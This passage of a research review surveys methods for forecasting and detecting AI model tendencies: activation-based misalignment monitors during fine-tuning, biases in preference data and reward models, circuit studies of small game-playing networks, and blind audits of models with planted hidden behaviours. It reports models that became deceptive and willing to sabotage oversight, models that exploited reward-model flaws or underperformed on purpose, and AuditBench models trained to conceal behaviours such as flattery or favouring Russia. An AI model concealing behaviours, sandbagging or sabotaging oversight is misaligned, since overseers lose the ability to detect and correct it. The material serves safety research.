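The feature rose with less bad data than it took to change behaviour. Each proportion was a separate training run, measured at the end, so this doesn't show whether the feature rises earlier in training. The model trained with 5% bad data showed no misalignment on that test. Its raised feature might be a false alarm, or it might indicate misbehaviour that is too rare for 44 prompts to reveal or of a kind they don't cover. Another result favours the last possibility. A model trained to cheat on coding problems also scored zero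 for misalignment and had a raised toxic-persona feature, but further tests found that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

### Do internals move first?

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured the timing within each run. Before training, they computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far its average activations had moved along each direction:

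Δsₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·dₜ

Here dₜ is the direction for trait t, h̄₀ is the average before training, and h̄ₖ is the average at checkpoint k. They then fitted a monitor that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the true rate was above 6%.

The researchers fitted monitors for four models on four training datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. The best monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on the rest. Other signals did worse:

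| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The poor result for autoencoder features is weak evidence about OpenAI's method, since these autoencoders had only 256 features. The monitor's result also depends on using a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a choice the researchers could make after seeing the test scores. With a linear formula instead, the monitor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints using the same seven directions.

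In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four, so the median lead was zero. This isn't surprising, because Nghiem and colleagues had fitted the monitor to the rate of misalignment at the current checkpoint. A monitor fitted to the rate fifty steps later might have given more warning. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so there may be some early signal.

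As it stands, the monitor is a substitute for repeated testing that uses fewer resources, but it has to be recalibrated for each new situation. When the researchers applied monitors from the four smaller models to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model's own training runs reduced the share it missed to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and refitting didn't restore reliable detection for them.

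A sharp turn in the direction of the weight update has been a less reliable signal. Earlier researchers reported that it happens at about the time misalignment appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for it while training Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They saw a sharp turn at step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and they saw none in the later phases.

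At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and protect it from further bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had also reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o. Their data were different, so answer length may not explain their result, but anyone forecasting how long realignment will last should check whether it does.

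### What preference data reward

Forecasters can also examine the training data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied seven datasets in which people, or sometimes other judges, had chosen between two replies. They turned each reply into a vector with a separate text encoder, subtracted one vector from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had only 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any pair. A language model described each feature, for example as "uses emojis", and the researchers discarded descriptions that didn't match the feature's behaviour on new pairs.

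They then estimated how each feature affects the choice:

P(first reply wins) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ is the logistic curve, which converts any number into a probability. People often prefer longer replies, so without ℓ any feature common in long replies would look popular.

Together, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, a language model trained to score replies as people would. Movva and colleagues calculated that the features captured 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing and 84% of the full text vectors' advantage.

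Preferences differed between the datasets. In HH-RLHF, people preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, refusing lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and the winning replies often complied with them.

This suggests that a reward model trained on the Arena votes would favour unsafe replies. When the researchers trained one, it was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other questions. Other researchers already knew that training on Arena data harms safety, so this was not a blind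 forecast, but the intervention does identify which examples were responsible.

It is often less clear what a model will learn from a pattern. In another dataset, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The voters were mostly centrist or left-leaning, so the likely reason is that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A model trained on these votes might learn to stay on topic, or it might learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it. The features describe the data, so they can't determine which of these a particular model will learn.

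### What a reward model inherits

The starting model can affect the result of training even when the data are identical. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten public reward models, some built from Google's Gemma and others from Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers then compared how the models ranked words about agency, such as "success", and words about communion, such as "love".

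Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the rankings followed bell curves of equal width, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% or 62% of the time.

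The same difference was present in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, both before and after chat training. To find the words that best distinguish two models, Christian and colleagues calculated

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

for each word, where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever say from dominating the results. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models.

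The ten public reward models also differed in other ways, so the researchers trained their own from small Llama and Gemma chat models, using the same data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed, and then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. In further runs, they needed roughly 100,000 or more comparisons to largely remove the difference, and even that many did not close the gap between reward models built from Qwen and those built from the other two. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

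A developer could therefore use the base model's word probabilities to predict which way a reward model will lean, before training it. Anyone who can see those probabilities could make this forecast without access to the model's activations. It is harder to predict how much of the bias will survive, since that depends on the amount of data and the training method.

### Forecasts before and during fine-tuning

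To forecast the effects of training, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran the original model on the proposed training examples and averaged its activations at the last token of each. They then added this average, scaled by a factor α, to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The idea is that the average carries whatever the data would teach, including patterns that a reader can't see.

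They tried this on data that teach a model to favour something without mentioning it. After training, Qwen3-14B answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The table gives the share of answers that named the target:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
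| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the fourth is badly wrong. Training on ordinary, unrelated data also cut the share of New York answers to 0.8%, so the drop seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning, which the method can't detect. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o found any sign of the four preferences in the same data, so the activations did contain useful information.

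However, Wang, Xu and colleagues did not fix their forecasts in advance. They tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. In one series for Reagan, the forecast was 18% with α at 1, 20% at 2 and 12% at 3, so a developer who hasn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which forecast to believe.

They also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on each of four other datasets. The rate rose for all four, as predicted, but the two datasets with the highest forecasts had the smallest increases. A developer who used the forecasts to choose the safest dataset would have picked one of the two with the largest increases.

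Behaviour alone can give better predictions once some training has taken place. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rate of a trait on the topic used for training, p, and its rate on another topic, p′, follow

Φ⁻¹(p′) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, and α and β are constants for that pair of topics. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If half the model's medical advice is unsafe, the formula predicts that about 31% of its advice on home repairs will be too. If 90% of the medical advice is unsafe, the prediction is about 61%.

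For each of 14 pairs of topics, a single line fitted to results from five models and many training settings accounted for at least 90% of the variation. When the researchers predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other models, the median share of variation explained was 94% for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. Making these predictions requires no access to the model's internals, but the model must already be trained, because p is its behaviour after training.

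Forecasts from training data can be made earliest, but on their own they predict the same result for every model trained on that data. The Llama and Gemma reward models show why that is a problem, and the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Researchers can use internals to distinguish between such models, but so far internals have mostly revealed tendencies that a model already has or that appear at about the same time as the signal.

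More information about a training run doesn't always improve a forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models predict the rest of a run's loss curve, which measures prediction error rather than any trait. On one run that ended with a loss of 0.526, Claude Opus 5 forecast 0.535 from the curve so far and 0.210 when it also had a full description of the run.

The jailbreak study is also the only one of these with preregistered predictions. One prediction was that vulnerability would lie between 0.1 and 0.9 at every model size, and all 36 models fell inside that range. The range is wide, and the predictions concern resistance to attack rather than preferences. None of the forecasts of traits or values had a comparable safeguard. Nghiem and colleagues came closest by testing monitors on datasets they hadn't used for fitting, but those monitors estimated current tendencies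 rather than forecasting later ones.

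## Circuit analysis of choices

Probes and monitors track quantities that correlate with a model's choices, and they often fail in situations unlike those their data came from. An investigator who knew which components produce a choice, and how they interact, might be able to predict what the model would do in quite different situations. Researchers have come closest to this in small networks that play board games, where each choice is a move and predictions are easy to check.

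### The corner and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters, takes an image of the whole maze as input, and starts from the bottom left. It earned a reward only for reaching the cheese, which during training was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

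In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a particular square. In the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) predicted the network's choice in about 5,000 such mazes from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the number of steps from the split to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered a lot. In one maze, the agent goes four squares out of its way for the cheese, but in another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it doesn't go two squares out of its way.

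These predictions use nothing from inside the network. A circuit-based forecast would have to be more accurate than they are to be useful. Mini and colleagues used the network's internals to find out how it tracks the cheese, and they don't report a forecast from those internals that could be compared with these predictions.

The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small sets of weights at every location in the picture. Its activations form grids called channels, and each channel works like a rough map of the maze. One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked through these by eye and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was.

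They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, this changed the network's most likely move where the routes split in 11% of 200 mazes, compared with 40% when the cheese was in different places. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they carry something else too.

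Next, the researchers set a single number in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations alone. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but it was much harder to send to some places than others. The researchers measured this by computing the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct route to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. With a probability of 0.647 per step, an agent would complete ten steps without a detour about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive by a longer route. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

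A reader of the forum post objected that channel 55 seems to encode where the cheese is, not a motivation to seek it. Alex Turner, who led the project, replied that any motivation has to reduce to simple operations like this one. The distinction may not matter much for steering the agent, but it matters for predicting what it will do. The channels indicate where the agent will go if it seeks the cheese, but whether it does depends on how later layers weight the cheese relative to the corner. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses these channels.

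Another of their experiments supports the reader's interpretation. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent ignore the cheese most of the time, but adding it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze worked in other mazes only if their cheese was in about the same place. These results are what we would expect if subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the agent without changing its preferences.

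### What readers predicted

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner (username TurnTrout) invited readers of the forum to predict the results before their release and promised to publish whatever the team had found. Shard theory is the view that trained networks acquire several goals, each active in different situations. The table shows the probabilities readers gave to three of the statements.

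| Statement | Readers' probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The network plans towards a single goal | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 80% | The team concluded that it has several goals |
| Some influence on its choices is easy to read and edit | 50%, 65%, 90%, 90% | True of the cheese channels |
| Editing at most 0.01% of activations can send it to a range of places | 1%, 10%, 15%, 35%, 40% | Often true towards the top right, less often elsewhere |

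Most readers were right to doubt that the network had a single goal. But two of the doubters put most of their probability on "something else weirder", and only one favoured the team's answer, which was that the network had several goals that depend on context. The team itself also judged which answer was right, using a theory it already held. Not every prediction was blind. One reader had talked with the team about the results, and the reader who gave 80% to a single goal may have answered after the results came out.

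Predictions about particular behaviours are easier to score. One reader gave a 90% probability that the agent would be more likely to take cheese that was closer to the corner, and the cheese's distance from the corner turned out to be the strongest factor. Another gave a 75% probability that the team wouldn't find an edit that sent the agent to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. Turner later guessed, without calculating the rates, that edits succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. If that guess is roughly right, the reader was too pessimistic about the top left but correct about the bottom right.

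The team's own predictions also had mixed results. Before the project, Turner had proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese affects the agent even after accounting for the number of steps. It shouldn't matter to an agent that only minimises the time to its reward, but shard theory suggested that it would, and the team's first analysis found that it did. A follow-up by Peli Grietzer, another member of the team, found strong evidence that the number of steps and the cheese's distance from the corner affect the agent, but only weak evidence that straight-line distance does. Grietzer also concluded that the effect of a fourth factor, which had the opposite sign from the one the team expected, was a statistical artifact.

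Turner did not record a prediction before editing channel 55, the most striking experiment. But Turner did give a 60% probability that adding and subtracting activations could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. Later steering experiments, including the one that controlled Gemma's choices between tasks, have confirmed this. Overall, knowledge of the maze network's internals helped the team predict the effects of edits, while the successful predictions about its ordinary behaviour were based on distances in the maze and general reasoning about its training.

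### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. Several teams have studied a type of network that learns the game from reward alone, with no built-in model of how the boxes move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that such a network's activations contain a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead.

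Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, fitted probes to an agent's activations to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. A probe for one square has only 160 parameters, yet it did far better than probes fitted to the board itself, so the network must already have computed most of the plan. Changing the plan inside the network also changed what the agent did.

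Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read without a probe. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value at a square means a box on that square will go right. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding parts of a path. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%.

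Editing the channels for box movements made the agent switch to a different chosen move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when earlier researchers used probes. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using probes worked 20.7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Probes for preferences could likewise give weight to channels that merely correlate with preferences.

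Some of the weights that connect the channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When there are two possible paths for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. In a level with two equally good paths, removing the weights that cause this suppression left both paths active.

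This account makes predictions about unfamiliar situations. The agent usually takes the shorter of two paths, as one would expect given that training deducted 0.1 points of reward for every move. Its path channels don't represent length, though an observer might conclude from its choices that it values short paths. It usually takes the shorter path because that path is the first to connect a box to a target, so it should take the longer one if that connects first. The researchers used this insight to make the agent take the longer path. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 to stabilise longer paths, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level.

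The agent's past choices would have led to the wrong prediction about the longer path. This is the clearest case of researchers using a mechanism to predict a choice that ordinary behaviour would not have suggested. The mechanism's main features also appeared in four other networks that the team trained independently. But this network was unusually easy to interpret because its channels have the same layout as the board, so a planned path shows up as a line of high values. Even so, the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

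### Forecasting votes from a language model's components

Language models have no such map, so researchers have to search for the components that matter. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, looked for components that encode political parties. In each layer of a transformer, the step that works on each token separately adds a sum to the residual stream:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

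Each v is a vector fixed in the weights, and each m is an activation that depends on the input. So a vector that makes a party's name more likely points the same way in every prompt, and the input only determines how strongly the model uses it.

To find these vectors, the researchers trained probes to recognise each party's positions, taken from voting-advice websites. They kept the vectors with unusually high or low cosine similarity to a probe and discarded those that failed a test of whether they influence the party's name. Then they gave the model descriptions of voters' age, gender, education, income, employment and political views. A party's score for each voter was the average of m over its vectors, weighted by each vector's cosine similarity to the probe. Across seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, six national elections and ten wordings of each description, they examined more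 than 24 million configurations.

Ball and colleagues compared the scores with surveys of real voters, so they were predicting people's preferences rather than the model's. This is why a model's internals could predict those preferences more accurately than its answers.

The internals came closer to the surveys than the models' answers did in many cases, but not all:

- In the United States and Britain, they did better on age, education and employment.
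- Household income gave large gains in Canada and mixed results in the United States.
- In Germany, they did well on demographics but poorly on attitudes to immigration. In New Zealand, it was the other way round.
- For political orientation, the advantage was largest in Britain and much smaller in the Netherlands.

The advantage was usually larger for chat models than for their base versions, which suggests that chat training moves a model's answers away from the survey results. The internals helped most when the model's answers were spread fairly evenly across the categories, and Ball and colleagues propose using this spread to decide when to rely on internals. However, the regression behind this proposal focused on cases where the internals had already done better, so it gives better evidence about the size of a gain than about when to expect one.

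"Forecast" is too strong a word, because all six elections were already over. Four took place in 2019, 2020 or 2021, before any of the seven models existed, so the models could have learned the results from their training data. Predicting an election that hasn't happened yet would be a better test.

The study did include a strong baseline, in which the prompt contained the same information about party positions. The models' answers were still worse than the internals for most parties. The researchers also amplified the chosen vectors while the model answered 1,280 questions unrelated to politics, such as which flavour of ice cream a voter would order. This made party names more likely, while amplifying random vectors didn't, so the chosen vectors do affect what the model writes. However, they are only the last part of a circuit, and the study doesn't trace how a description of a retired voter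 with a university degree activates them.

### When removing a component misleads

Researchers could look for the rest of a circuit by removing components, but when they remove an important one, others often seem to compensate, and the model behaves almost as before. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that these other components aren't compensating for the loss.

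They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to say whether a statement was true or false. In each model, a "core" of one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right answer and the wrong one. The researchers didn't simply delete the core. They set each of its neurons to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activation on a given statement and its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and Δ is the second activation minus the first. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = 0 its activation carries no information about which statement is true, and at λ = −1 it has its activation on the opposite statement.

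They then measured how much each of the other components contributes to the correct verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution E is close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ measures how the component responds to the core. Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −3. In the normal model, the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the correct verdict. If a researcher removes the core's signal, the component contributes +1. Its contribution changes only because the signal it was opposing is gone, though it can look as if the component has started to compensate for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Its response makes the model's performance fall less than it otherwise would, so a researcher who looks only at the fall will underestimate the core's effect.

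Of the 81 components they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is a fairly easy test, because ½ and −½ lie between the values used for fitting. When the researchers pushed the core well beyond λ = −1, the response levelled off and was no longer linear.

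The weights alone partly predict which components will respond. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches the direction each component reads from it. Components with a closer match tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The measure predicts only the size of the slope, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a component that reinforces the core. The correlations also come from a single task with a one-word answer, and nobody knows whether the measure would work for preferences.

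Their result still bears on earlier deletion experiments. Setting a neuron to zero corresponds to a different λ for each pair of statements, so the same deletion can remove the signal for one pair and reverse it for another. When Gilg and colleagues deleted their preference direction from Gemma's activations, its choices hardly changed. The direction may be unnecessary for those choices, or counterweights may have hidden its importance. Varying the strength of the direction in small steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did with the core, could help distinguish these explanations.

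### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even careful experiments may not identify just one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks to compute logical functions, which let them list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

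The function "A or B, but not both" shows how this can happen. A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B" separately, and answer yes when only the first is true. It could also compute "A without B" and "B without A", and answer yes when either is true. The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so researchers who assume the first may look for a component that computes "A and B" in a network that has none.

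Méloux and colleagues discuss a possible reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if its purpose is to predict and control a network. This is clearly right about prediction for a function of two yes-or-no inputs, since both methods agree in all four possible cases. But a language model can receive an unlimited variety of prompts, and researchers can check a circuit on only a small sample of them, so two circuits that agree on the sample may disagree on other prompts.

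Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze network with the cheese always in the exact top-right square. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right square" explained its training behaviour equally well, but only the second predicted what it did once the cheese was somewhere else. Prediction therefore doesn't require a unique explanation, but the remaining explanations must agree about the case being predicted, and if they disagree, that case is the one to test.

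Nobody appears to have published a full circuit for a large language model's preference. Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's choices between tasks, but they didn't identify the attention heads and neurons that compare the tasks. Lindsey and colleagues have traced many circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that each explanation is valid only for the prompt it came from. An explanation of why a model chose a story over a word list in one conversation may therefore give no basis for predicting its choice in the next.

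## Blind tests on models with planted tendencies

If a chat model's suspected bias towards one country's interests doesn't show up in a few hundred test conversations, the bias may be rare or may not exist. Researchers who plant a tendency in a model know it exists, so they can ask an investigator who hasn't been told what it is to find it.

### How a blind test works

Researchers fine-tune an ordinary chat model until it reliably behaves in some distinctive way, such as flattering every user. They then train it not to admit this. An investigator examines the model and submits a description of the behaviour, and a judge who knows the right answer grades the description.

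Without the training against confession, models often describe planted behaviours when someone asks, and the investigator needs no other tool.

In an early test in 2025, three of four human teams found the hidden objective of a model that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. In another test, ten detection methods failed to reliably identify models that were underperforming on purpose. A human team can take each test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. But a language model acting as the investigator can start every run without that knowledge, so researchers can repeat a test with different tools and compare the success rates.

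Planted tendencies may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers typically plant them with thousands of examples on one theme, in a short final stage of training, whereas a chat model's ordinary preferences develop from a huge mixture of data over several stages. The investigator also knows there is something to find and often has the original model for comparison.

### The traces of narrow training

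In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's activations can reveal a lot about the narrow dataset it was finetuned on. They compared 33 finetuned models with the originals. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong instructions for baking cakes. Six gave bad advice, six hid a word in a guessing game, and one had learned to love cats from sequences of numbers.

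The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. They recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences:

δ̄ⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Here h′ⱼ is the fine-tuned model's activation at token j, and hⱼ is the original's. This average contained many signs of the model's special topic, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the model even where the topic didn't come up. When the researchers converted the differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the topic at the most informative token. The cat model's words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the cat model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

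They then gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the broad training objective of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator with 50 prompts but no activation results. For most models, an answer needed little more than the general topic to count as correct. Under a stricter standard that also required details, the scores were 30% and 1%.

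Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h̃ = h′ + P(h − h′), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps only the component along δ̄. In all three models tested, the replacement worsened predictions on the training documents. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary web text, as expected if the trace were overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, predictions on web text got slightly worse, but control replacements had a similar effect.

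Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The planted topic was still detectable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model from before chat training, so the narrow dataset's trace obscured any trace of chat training. Ordinary preferences probably come in large part from broad training, so this result is discouraging for attempts to find them in the same way.

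Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no investigator's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the general topic.

### The same tendency, planted differently

A weaker trace can also mean that the model learned less. In one of the Llama models, mixing removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less firmly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by adjusting the training so that models with the same tendency showed it about equally often. (A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model with a planted behaviour.) They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to have false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

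The models still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. One tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data made the oracle substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons, made it more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four. Weaker learning may therefore explain part of the effect Minder and colleagues found.

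Tendencies were especially hard to identify in two kinds of model. For the first, the researchers mixed the planted examples into the model's normal preference optimisation. For the second, they trained a fresh model on the replies of a model that already had the tendency. An investigator using the oracle identified the tendency 16.3% of the time in the second kind, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning datasets have an unnatural style that leaves its own trace in a model, and that models trained on another model's replies don't inherit this trace.

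These models are small and their tendencies are harmless. But natural preferences probably arise in ways that resemble the harder cases, so success on ordinary planted models may overstate how well a tool will work elsewhere. Researchers don't agree on how to make a realistic planted model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while *How to train your model organism* (2026), a paper on medical models, recommends leaving chat data out. For now, it makes sense to test each tool on models trained in several ways.

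### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this on a larger scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, like flattery and self-promotion, appear in many replies, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

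The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

The researchers then used an automated attacker to get the models to confess their planted behaviours, and had another language model rewrite the replies to remove the admissions. They trained half the models only to imitate the rewritten replies. They used a method called KTO to train the other half to avoid the original confessions as well, and these models resisted questioning better. There were 56 models in total, because each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways and combined with both methods of preventing confession.

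The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It did 16 runs on each target with each tool, so each tool's score comes from 896 runs.

With ten guesses, an investigator could sometimes be right by luck, for example by listing flattery, self-promotion and excessive agreement for almost any chat model. To measure this effect, one could run the same investigator on a model with nothing planted and count how often it guessed each of the 14 behaviours. Luck can't easily explain differences between tools, though, because the number of guesses was the same for every tool.

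With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It has a second language model write varied opening passages, which the target continues as plain text, outside the chat format. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and taught only to imitate the rewritten replies. Those models had learned from documents about PRISM-4 and could produce similar ones, so much of the tool's success probably comes from recovering the training data. A natural preference wouldn't usually have thousands of documents describing it.

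The researchers also tried five white-box tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into words. On average, they helped with only one class of model:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
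| Conversations | Imitation only | About 34% in both cases |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

On the models in the last row, nine of the twelve extra white-box and black-box tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

White-box tools helped much more with some models than their averages suggest. One of the models trained on documents expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in one run out of 16 with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoders helped because they showed features related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about policy. But two black-box tools reached 15. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The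 investigator discovered that tendency by making the model write the user's messages, in which the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

### Why good evidence didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools partly by telling a classifier the planted behaviour and having it judge whether each tool output pointed towards that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator, which wasn't told the behaviour.

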